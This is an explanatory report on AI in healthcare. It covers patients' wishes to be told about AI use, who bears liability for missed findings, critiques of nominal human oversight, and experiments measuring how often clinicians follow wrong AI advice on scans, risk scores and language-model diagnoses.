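Patients can't ask whether their doctor questioned the AI's advice if they don't know the doctor received any. Yam and colleagues found that 72% of US adults consider it extremely or very important to be told when a healthcare provider uses AI in their care. About eight in ten wanted to know if AI was analysing their scans or making a diagnosis, and 56% wanted to know even if it was only scheduling an appointment. Most (63%) wanted more say over whether providers use AI, and 21% were content with the say they had.

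British respondents gave similar answers. For each of four possible uses of AI in the NHS, including reviewing X-rays and suggesting diagnoses from test results, 58% to 63% of people in the King's survey thought patients should be told in advance and be able to opt out. UK law only requires the NHS to tell patients clearly if AI processes their personal data. A privacy notice on a website can be enough, and the NHS doesn't have to offer an opt-out from AI that helps clinicians with direct care. King's cites a Patients Association report that only 10% of patients say they have been clearly informed about AI in their care. The commission has recommended a new expectation that patients will be informed.

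Clinicians have reasons not to tell patients about every use of AI. The 2025 paper *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* points out that doctors have long used decision-support tools, such as automatic readers of heart tracings, usually without discussing them with patients. The Council of Europe considers it a difficult question whether clinicians should always disclose their use of AI. Patients may also stop reading notices if they get one at every appointment.

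Disclosure can also damage trust in the doctor. Moritz Reis and colleagues tested this in 2025 by showing 1,276 US adults advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements didn't mention AI, while others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even when they used it only for administration. The differences were mostly small, and participants knew the doctors only from the advertisements, whereas a patient may have known their doctor for years.

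Patients could also be less likely to mention sensitive matters, such as past drug use, if they knew that AI was processing the consultation, according to a University of Edinburgh study reported in Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. Doctors would then have less information to check the AI's advice against.

Doctors who use AI without telling patients risk losing more trust if they are found out than they would by disclosing it. In experiments published in 2025, mostly in settings outside medicine, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that admitting to using AI reduced other people's trust, but being exposed by someone else reduced it more. Saying only "we use AI" also doesn't tell patients how much the doctor relied on it, which many want to know. A radiologist who read the scan herself before looking at the software's marks could tell the patient so.

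### Who answers for a missed finding

People don't agree on whom to blame when a clinician using AI misses something on a scan. King's asked whom they would hold most responsible:

| Most responsible | Share |
|---|---|
| The doctor or other professional using the AI | 34% |
| The NHS trust or hospital that introduced it | 24% |
| No single party, because responsibility would be shared | 20% |
| The regulators that approved it | 10% |
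| The company that developed it | 6% |

The doctor was the most common single answer, but more people chose one of the three kinds of organisation (40% in total). The question didn't specify whether the AI had also missed the problem or had flagged it, only for the doctor to dismiss it, and people might well have answered differently if they had known which.

The law on liability is also unclear. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group that answered the commission's call for evidence thought the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient can't sue the software. The UK government report summarises a meeting of 18 legal, clinical and regulatory organisations, where participants said that liability often falls on healthcare professionals even though they have little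 influence over a tool's design. Manufacturers can reinforce this by describing a product as "decision support", which implies that the decision was entirely the doctor's. Patients may also not know that AI influenced their care, and may struggle to prove that it caused the harm.

The commission's principle is that nobody should be responsible for something they can't understand, control or act on. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomes this in *Safe, Fast and Trusted*. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, also agrees but is disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. Without such a change, the principle may be hard to enforce against a manufacturer. Experts at a Harvard Medical School meeting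 proposed that clinicians stay legally responsible for their decisions and that AI companies accept part of the liability if their tools contribute to harm.

### How fear of a lawsuit could change decisions

A doctor who expects blame for disagreeing with AI has a reason to agree with it, whatever the scan shows. Two American experiments have tested how potential jurors would judge such cases.

In 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect the doctor. Legal scholars had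 expected doctors to avoid following unusual AI advice for fear of being sued, but these results suggest that jurors would be less likely to penalise doctors for following it than the scholars assumed.

In a 2025 study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues told participants about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan and been sued by the patient. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if AI had found the abnormality than if AI had missed it too.

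| Missed abnormality | Sided with the patient when AI found it | Sided with the patient when AI missed it too |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 73% | 50% |
| Lung cancer | 79% | 64% |

An AI system that had also missed the abnormality gave the radiologist little more protection than having no AI. But a radiologist who gives a wrong all-clear after the AI flags an abnormality stands to lose a good deal in court. The safest course legally is therefore to act on every flag, including the many false ones, which would expose patients to unnecessary scans and biopsies. Participants were more lenient in the brain-bleed case when they learned how often the AI's flags were wrong, so radiologists may find it easier to dismiss a flag if hospitals record and publish the tool's false alarms.

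A doctor who follows a flag for this reason isn't showing automation bias. They may be convinced the shadow is harmless and order the biopsy anyway, so a warning about trusting software too much won't change their decision.

These experiments probably overstate the pressure on British doctors. Participants read a short story alone, with no lawyers, expert witnesses or fellow jurors. In England, judges decide clinical negligence cases without a jury, and the NHS generally pays compensation on behalf of its hospital staff. British doctors can still face a complaint or a professional investigation. But English law also gives doctors a reason to question advice, since a doctor who accepts obviously wrong advice without thinking may be negligent.

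### Oversight in name only

Critics of this compromise doubt that the clinician really has control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after iced-up sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect. The pilots suddenly had to take over, with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and much of the early blame fell on them.

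AI healthcare companies used a similar image when they met the commission's team. They worried that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who take responsibility for errors that the AI and the wider system helped to cause.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued in a 2022 review of 41 human oversight policies that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, and that the policies worsen the problem by making faulty algorithms seem safe. An agency can defend a poor tool by pointing to the official who signs off each decision, and a hospital could do the same with a doctor who has only a few seconds for each alert.

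Supporters of human oversight can accept much of this and conclude that oversight needs better design. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from a University of Cambridge initiative, agrees that a person can be responsible in name only for a decision the system has already settled. It proposes protecting human judgement through policies, evidence requirements and limits on what AI may do. That could mean giving radiologists time to disagree, or having them record a view before they see the AI's output. Experiments can test whether such measures work.

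Green proposes a stricter remedy than redesign: an institution would have to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it, and drop the tool if it can't. In medicine, this would mean testing the doctor and the software together, with some wrong advice included, instead of approving the software and assuming that the doctor will catch its mistakes. Such tests are expensive, and a hospital that waits for them may go without a useful tool in the meantime. The delay is easier to justify for a tool that diagnoses cancer than for one that drafts letters, and the workshop participants wanted regulators to set their priorities in roughly the same way.

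Even with well-designed oversight, a doctor can't check a risk score at the bedside, because that takes the records of thousands of patients. The doctor can fairly be held responsible for examining the patient and responding sensibly to the score, but only a hospital or manufacturer with those records can be responsible for the score's accuracy.

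## Do clinicians follow wrong advice on scans and risk scores?

Letting clinicians overrule AI advice protects patients from its mistakes only if the clinicians notice them. In experiments with scans and heart tracings, clinicians at every level of experience sometimes followed wrong advice. The best-known results probably exaggerate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice. In most studies that included a comparison with no advice, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 7 to 12 percentage points. Far fewer experiments have tested wrong risk scores.

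### Early computer aids

In the late 1990s, long before modern AI, radiologists began using software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues reported that British mammogram readers who used such software were less likely to detect the cancers it had failed to mark than those who worked without it.

Results from other early studies differed. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, found four studies in which inaccurate software lowered both sensitivity and specificity. In four others, readers with software found more of the abnormalities but raised more false alarms. A few studies found no automation bias. In one of these, the suggested explanation was that the software's false marks mostly fell on places that wouldn't have misled a person, so readers easily dismissed them.

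Goddard also pooled four healthcare experiments that compared clinicians who received wrong computer advice with clinicians who received none. Doctors interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) in three of them, and nurses looked for errors in drug orders in the fourth. Clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases with wrong advice (54%) and in 172 of 407 with no advice (42%). The risk of a mistake was 1.26 times as high with wrong advice (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

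More than three-quarters of the mistakes in the advised group would probably have happened anyway, since clinicians without advice went wrong so often.

In four other studies, researchers recorded clinicians' answers before and after the clinicians used a computer system. Clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases, but they usually changed more answers from wrong to right. In one study, the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though clinicians abandoned a right answer in 7% of cases. Some of these systems only looked up information, so clinicians had to draw their own conclusions.

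Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 papers in *Automation bias*. They say that decision-support systems mostly improve performance but that people often overlook the new errors these systems introduce. A legal study, *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, quotes their conclusion that automation bias seems "fairly robust and generic" across fields.

### Wrong ratings and missing marks on mammograms

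Dratsch and colleagues asked their 27 radiologists to rate each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. To build trust in the supposed AI system, its first ten suggestions were all correct. The 40 test cases followed, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
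|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures include no unaided ratings, so they can't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, but the suggestions almost certainly misled many of the inexperienced radiologists. If the suggestions had misled none of them, that group's unaided accuracy would be about 20%, which is implausibly low for radiologists.

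The experiment also scored only the radiologists' ratings, not what they would have done next. Some neighbouring ratings lead to the same action, such as a biopsy, so a wrong rating doesn't always affect the patient.

In the eye-tracking study of ten NHS readers, the readers' median sensitivity on examinations where the software had missed a cancer was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the software was wrong. Sánchez considers the result preliminary because the study was small and its 60 examinations deliberately included many software errors.

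Clinicians may find it particularly hard to resist AI's advice when it fails to mark an abnormality, because they have no mark to disagree with. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Doctors don't necessarily expect this of themselves. In a survey described in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 73% of dermatologists said they would be no less likely to biopsy a lesion they suspected was malignant if AI called it benign. But they were considering a lesion they already suspected, and someone who sees no mark on a mammogram may never look closely enough to suspect anything.

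### Wrong diagnoses on chest X-rays

Doctors follow wrong advice from people about as readily as wrong advice from AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Two suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all eight, but half the participants read that the suggestions came from an AI system and the other half that they came from an experienced radiologist.

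Radiologists rated advice as lower quality when they thought it came from AI, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong. A doctor's stated scepticism about AI is therefore weak evidence that they will catch its mistakes.

Among radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses, 44% accepted one and 28% rejected both, so they accepted about half of the wrong advice. Among the other doctors, 42% accepted both, 41% accepted one and 17% rejected both, so they accepted about 62% of it.

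Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify such a group. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both by chance. The observed figures are only about three percentage points higher. Some doctors may well be more easily misled than others, but researchers would need to give each doctor many more wrong diagnoses to find out.

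This experiment didn't include unaided readings either. Some of the doctors would have made the same mistakes alone, especially because the panel chose some X-rays to test known blind spots. Doctors also saw the advice from the start, so they couldn't form their own opinion first. They were less confident when they were wrong, which suggests that some accepted the advice despite doubts.

Another experiment gives a clearer estimate of the harm because clinicians first judged some cases without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes the experiment, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or removing enough carbon dioxide. They saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory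 results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised this to 75.9%. A systematically biased model, which made the same kind of error for a whole group of patients, lowered it to 61.7%, and showing clinicians an explanation of the predictions made no significant difference. Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI could be biased in this way.

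The 11-point fall is much smaller than the gaps in the mammogram experiment, but it is a better measure of harm because it is a drop from the clinicians' unaided accuracy. These clinicians could also check the model against laboratory results or the patient's symptoms, whereas the radiologists had only the mammogram.

### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict all this. The researchers asked 223 dermatologists, mostly recruited through their professional association in Germany, to classify 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a slider from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malignant"), saw a simulated AI's rating of the same lesion, and could then change their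 answer. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate overall, but not that it was wrong on five particular images.

Most dermatologists hardly moved. The researchers measured this with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between a person's first answer and the advice that the person then covers:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a dermatologist first answered 70, the AI said 20 and the dermatologist then answered 65, they moved a tenth of the way towards the AI's answer, which is a weight of 0.1. The average weight was about 0.1 for both right and wrong advice, though it was slightly higher for right advice, and the difference was statistically significant. The radiologists tested by Agarwal and colleagues moved a little more, about 18% closer to the AI's predictions.

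The next table counts how often the AI's advice changed whether an answer was right.

| First answer | AI advice | Number of cases | Second answer right | Second answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 | 82 |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 | 543 |

Dermatologists corrected only 10% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, and abandoned 14% of their right answers when it was wrong. Küper and colleagues fairly describe this as a high level of self-reliance, but it doesn't show that dermatologists were good at telling right advice from wrong. Their overall accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%, while copying the AI every time would have scored 79%.

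In this experiment, under-reliance caused far more mistakes than over-reliance. Dermatologists kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one in 1,245 cases (23% of the total) and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 82 (1.5%). This supports the view that clinicians should give AI predictions more weight, at least when the AI is clearly more accurate than they are.

The scoring explains part of the pattern. An answer counted as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. On a malignant lesion, a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 45 after good advice was still marked wrong, while one who moved only from 62 to 59 after bad advice went from right to wrong.

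On the images the AI got wrong, even these self-reliant doctors became less accurate after seeing its advice, falling from 51% of cases correct to 44%. That fall of 7 percentage points is not much smaller than the 11-point fall in Jabbour's experiment. The two results seem further apart than they are because one paper emphasises how rarely doctors changed their minds and the other how much accuracy they lost.

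Doctors may be much more willing to order a test when AI prompts them to than to change a diagnosis. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed chest X-rays to 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye. Some of the patients had a pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung and can make it collapse. The doctors initially answered "no pneumothorax" in 339 cases where a subtle one was present. After the AI drew a box around the pneumothorax, they said they would order a CT scan in 211 of those cases (62%).

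A doctor can order a scan without being convinced, and a box on the image shows where to look, whereas the slider in the dermatology study did not. But Cırıl and colleagues used only images that the AI had read correctly, so their results can't show whether doctors would have followed false alerts as readily. About 30% of the paired answers were also inconsistent, so the exact figure is uncertain.

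### How the results compare

| Experiment | Right with no advice | Right with wrong advice | Right with right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs and drug orders, pooled by Goddard | 58% | 46% | Not pooled |
| Mammogram ratings, inexperienced radiologists | Not measured | 20% | 80% |
| Mammogram ratings, very experienced radiologists | Not measured | 46% | 82% |
| Cancers that the software missed, eye-tracking study | 71% | 39% | Not applicable |
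| Chest X-rays, radiologists | Not measured | About 50% | About 90% |
| Chest X-rays, other doctors | Not measured | About 38% | About 75% |
| Respiratory failure | 73% | 62% | 76% |
| Skin lesions that the AI got wrong | 51% | 44% | Not applicable |

Among the studies with an unaided comparison, the eye-tracking study stands out with a loss of 32 points. Its small size may explain some of this. It also measured whether clinicians noticed something easy to overlook, while clinicians in the other studies mostly judged something already in front of them.

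### Experience

Experienced clinicians are less likely to follow wrong advice, but even the most experienced sometimes do. When the AI was wrong in the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. On chest X-rays, radiologists rejected more wrong diagnoses than did doctors who read such images less often.

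More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and used its advice less, whether that advice was right or wrong. The AI improved accuracy by about one point both for dermatologists with up to five years of experience and for those with more. Accuracy did not differ significantly with experience.

The least experienced clinicians may also have the most to gain from good advice. Goddard found that inexperienced users were more prone to automation bias but improved the most overall. A follow-up to the chest X-ray experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, reached a similar conclusion. Some evidence supports the concern that newly qualified staff will defer to software, but keeping accurate software from them could do more harm than good.

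Software can make the most skilled readers worse at interpreting difficult scans. In 2013, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 50 readers had interpreted 180 mammograms with and without the older kind of software. The software helped the 44 less discriminating readers find relatively easy cancers, most of which it had marked. But the six best readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. Presumably only they could often detect such cancers unaided, so their detection rate had the most room to fall. An average across all 50 readers would have hidden this effect, though six readers are too few to confirm it.

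### Difficulty, time pressure and the share of wrong advice

Clinicians are most likely to follow wrong advice when they are unsure. Gaube and colleagues found that doctors' accuracy differed most between right and wrong advice on X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. On one easier X-ray, most doctors were right whatever the advice. Dermatologists who were confident in their first answer were less likely to abandon it for wrong advice, and they were right more often.

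Real AI systems tend to fail on faint or unusual abnormalities, some of which are also hard for people to detect. The simulated AI in the dermatology study made its mistakes on images chosen without regard to difficulty, so those mistakes may have been easier to reject than a real system's.

Time pressure probably makes over-reliance worse, but none of the imaging experiments tested this by randomly giving some clinicians less time than others. The best evidence comes from other fields. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that people monitor automated systems less carefully when several tasks compete for their attention. Doctors often work in such conditions in hospitals, but usually don't in online experiments. An editorial published with Jabbour's experiment also predicted that time pressure would compound clinicians' errors.

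Some studies limit every participant's time. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, doctors had two minutes for each written case. That makes the task more like work in a busy clinic, but because every doctor had the same limit, the study can't show what difference it made. Pressure can also make people more careful. Goddard cites a study in which harder tasks led participants to inspect the data more closely and perform better.

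The share of wrong advice was 21% for skin lesions, 25% for chest X-rays and 30% for mammogram ratings after the ten trust-building cases. It was 52% in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of language-model advice by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026). The experiments differ in too many other ways to show how this share affects reliance.

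Research on automation suggests that people become less watchful as a system becomes more reliable. Several of the studies Goddard reviewed found more complacency with systems that were highly but not perfectly reliable, and users sometimes performed better with fairly unreliable systems because they stayed alert. If clinicians behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of an AI system's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer. The total number they miss could still fall, because the system would make fewer mistakes.

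### Risk scores and treatment predictions

There is much less evidence on wrong risk scores than on wrong advice about scans. One reason is that researchers can put a false mark on a mammogram whose correct reading is known, but they don't know a single patient's correct risk, so they have nothing to compare a score with. They could still test the effect of scores by showing two groups of doctors the same patient record, with a score of 5% for one group and 25% for the other, and comparing the tests they order. The studies below instead tested treatment recommendations, most of them for sepsis.

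The clearest result on wrong advice comes from a 2021 psychiatry study, in which Maia Jacobs and colleagues gave 220 clinicians written cases of patients with major depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant. Some cases came with a recommendation from a machine-learning tool. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it matched the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists.

The recommendations didn't significantly improve the clinicians' choices of antidepressant. Wrong recommendations with a brief, easily understood explanation made their choices significantly worse. This is evidence of over-reliance outside imaging, but only for one way of presenting the recommendations. Experts also often disagree about which antidepressant will suit a patient, so a choice that differs from the consensus isn't necessarily a bad one.

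Intensive care doctors appear to use treatment predictions more selectively. In 2023, Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues gave 24 intensive care clinicians recommendations from an AI system and watched them think aloud as they made decisions about patients with sepsis. Some ignored the recommendations and some relied on them. Others considered them alongside their own view, or did what the researchers called "negotiating", adopting one part of a recommendation and rejecting another.

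Doctors can accept part of an AI's advice, which a simple count of advice followed or rejected doesn't capture. A doctor might agree that a patient needs a drug to raise their blood pressure but give a smaller dose than the AI suggested. The study can't show whether such compromises are better than the original advice, because even the best sepsis treatment sometimes fails and doctors vary widely in how they treat sepsis.

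In a larger experiment, also from 2023, Myura Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe two drugs for a series of patients. The doctors saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with an explanation. AI suggestions significantly influenced the doses they chose, though this is over-reliance only if the suggestions were wrong. More experienced doctors were neither more nor less influenced than others.

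In a 2024 study, Nagendran's team tested how 19 intensive care doctors responded to unsafe advice in a hospital simulation suite. Eye-tracking showed that the doctors paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests they noticed something was wrong. But an unsafe dose may be unusually easy to notice because experienced doctors know the normal range, whereas a risk score of 10% that should have been 20% looks ordinary.

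The best evidence on wrong probabilities may therefore be Jabbour's experiment, in which the model estimated how likely each of three conditions was. Wrong estimates lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, even though clinicians could check them against symptoms, test results and an X-ray. Clinicians would have less to check a score against if it predicted something months or years ahead, so they might be easier to mislead. They might equally give such a score little weight because it requires no immediate decision. None of these experiments can show which is more likely.

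They also leave out omission errors. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model raised no alert for two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. If nurses watched those patients less closely because no alert had appeared, this could do more harm than the false alerts. Testing this would require comparing how staff monitor similar patients with and without the software.

### Why planted errors do not give the rate of harm

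Estimating harm in a clinic requires knowing how often the advice is wrong and how many extra mistakes clinicians make when it is. Experiments with planted errors give only a rough estimate of the second.

Suppose that 7 in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have a cancer that a reader could find, and that the software fails to mark one in ten of these cancers. There would then be 70 unmarked cancers per 100,000 women screened. If the software lowered readers' sensitivity for those cancers by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study, they would miss about 22 more of them. These extra misses are serious for the women concerned, but much rarer than one might expect from a fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%. The estimate leaves out any extra cancers that readers find because the software marked them.

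Disease is also far more common in test sets than in screening clinics. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Readers who expect cancer in every second woman may search more carefully, or recall more women, than they normally would.

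Other features of the experiments could push the results in either direction:

- Participants know that researchers are studying them, and may check the advice more carefully than usual. But no patient will suffer if they are wrong, so they may also take less care.
- Experimenters often design wrong advice to be believable. The chest X-ray experiment gave doctors a set of plausible findings to support each wrong diagnosis, whereas real software sometimes makes mistakes that no doctor would believe.
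- In a hospital, a colleague or a further test may catch the error. This helps more with false alarms than with missed disease, because a patient who gets the all-clear usually has no further tests.

Studies of routine care avoid some of these problems but are harder to carry out. *Black Box Warning* cites one about computer readings of ECGs that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. Clinicians caught the mistake in most cases, but they accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent blood clots. Doctors have long known that this older kind of software misreads heart rhythms, so they may have trusted it less than they would a newer tool with a better record.

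## Do clinicians follow wrong advice from language models?

Doctors sometimes follow wrong advice from language models, but experiments give only a rough idea of how much less accurate this makes them. In the best-known trial, doctors whose AI advice contained planted errors scored about 12 points lower than doctors whose advice had none. No group in that trial worked without AI, so the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice.

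### How written advice differs from a flag or a score

A flag on a mammogram is a single claim that a radiologist can check by looking at the image. A language model's answer about a patient may contain a dozen claims, including a list of diagnoses, the evidence for each, the tests to order and a treatment. Some can be right and others wrong. For example, an answer might correctly diagnose pneumonia but recommend an antibiotic the patient is allergic to. A doctor who confirms the diagnosis may then trust the rest too readily.

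Clinicians also choose when to ask a language model, whereas alerts appear automatically. A doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis may never ask. Those who do ask are probably unsure, and in the imaging experiments unsure clinicians were the most likely to follow wrong advice.

How a doctor describes a case affects the model's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports an experiment with 21 models. When researchers added an expert clinician's input to the cases, 20 of the models ranked the correct diagnosis higher on average. When they added misleading input, 17 ranked it lower, and all 21 included it less often in their top three. If a doctor's description of a patient reflects a mistaken diagnosis, the model may therefore repeat it, and the doctor may take that for independent confirmation.

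Doctors can't easily tell from the writing whether an answer came from a machine. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five internal medicine physicians read 62 discussions of difficult cases, half written by an AI system and half by physicians for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The readers correctly identified the source of only 16 (26%), fewer than they would have by guessing. They also rated the AI's discussions higher.

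Fluent writing could make doctors trust an answer more than it deserves. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Explanations and citations

Written reasons could also protect doctors, because they make a diagnosis easier to check, as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

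*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations with other kinds. The researchers asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, with help from an image-reading AI. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence level, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-4V. The table shows by how many percentage points participants' accuracy changed after they saw the AI's output.

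| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

People followed the AI's advice most when it came with a written explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong. The group given written explanations still had the largest gain in overall accuracy, 7.7 points, because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images.

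The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without a written explanation. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says experts can test an explanation against what they already know, but less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

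That may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate.

Medical students who did the same task seemed to defer to the AI more than physicians did. But Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Each participant saw two or three images that the AI got wrong. At an accuracy of 11.5%, about three-quarters of physicians would get all of those images wrong even if they ignored the AI. Students would look more deferential than physicians if they simply knew less.

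The measure is more useful for comparing randomly assigned groups of physicians. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher for those who saw the AI's answer before giving their own.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best when given a prediction without an explanation. Their accuracy rose by about 8 points more than it did with a written explanation, but chance could easily account for that difference.

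Citations can also make a wrong answer look well founded. In the dermatology experiment in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the physicians also judged whether the passages the AI cited supported its answer before deciding whether to change their own answers.

| Situation | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
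| Physician first right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians didn't reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but didn't prove the answer. They rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already convinced by it may have rated the citations generously, rather than being persuaded by them. The second row also covers only 48 decisions.

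### The trial in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of wrong advice from a language model, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

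Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and read diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o. For 22 physicians, these recommendations had no planted errors. For the other 22, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases. The researchers meant these errors to be subtle but clinically significant, and identifiable by a trained doctor, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI.

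Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in graded the answers.

| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

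The two rows overlap a good deal because the final reasoning score depends heavily on whether the physician reached the right diagnosis. Physicians also got credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps, but most of these items earned one point each, while choosing the best diagnosis earned 18. The researchers' first plan, recorded in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), would have given the best diagnosis two points.

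An adjusted difference estimates what the gap would have been if the groups had been alike in other respects, such as experience. With only 22 people in each group, random assignment can easily make one group slightly stronger. Suppose the physicians whose advice contained errors would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others if everyone had received the same advice. Their greater ability would have hidden 2.4 points of the effect, so the full gap would be 11.6 + 2.4 = 14.0 points. The adjustment probably corrected for an imbalance of this kind.

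Even the adjusted figure may understate the effect of wrong advice, because it is an average over all six cases and only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap on those with errors was about 23 points. Physicians who never consulted the AI presumably weren't misled by it, so the gap was probably larger among those who did.

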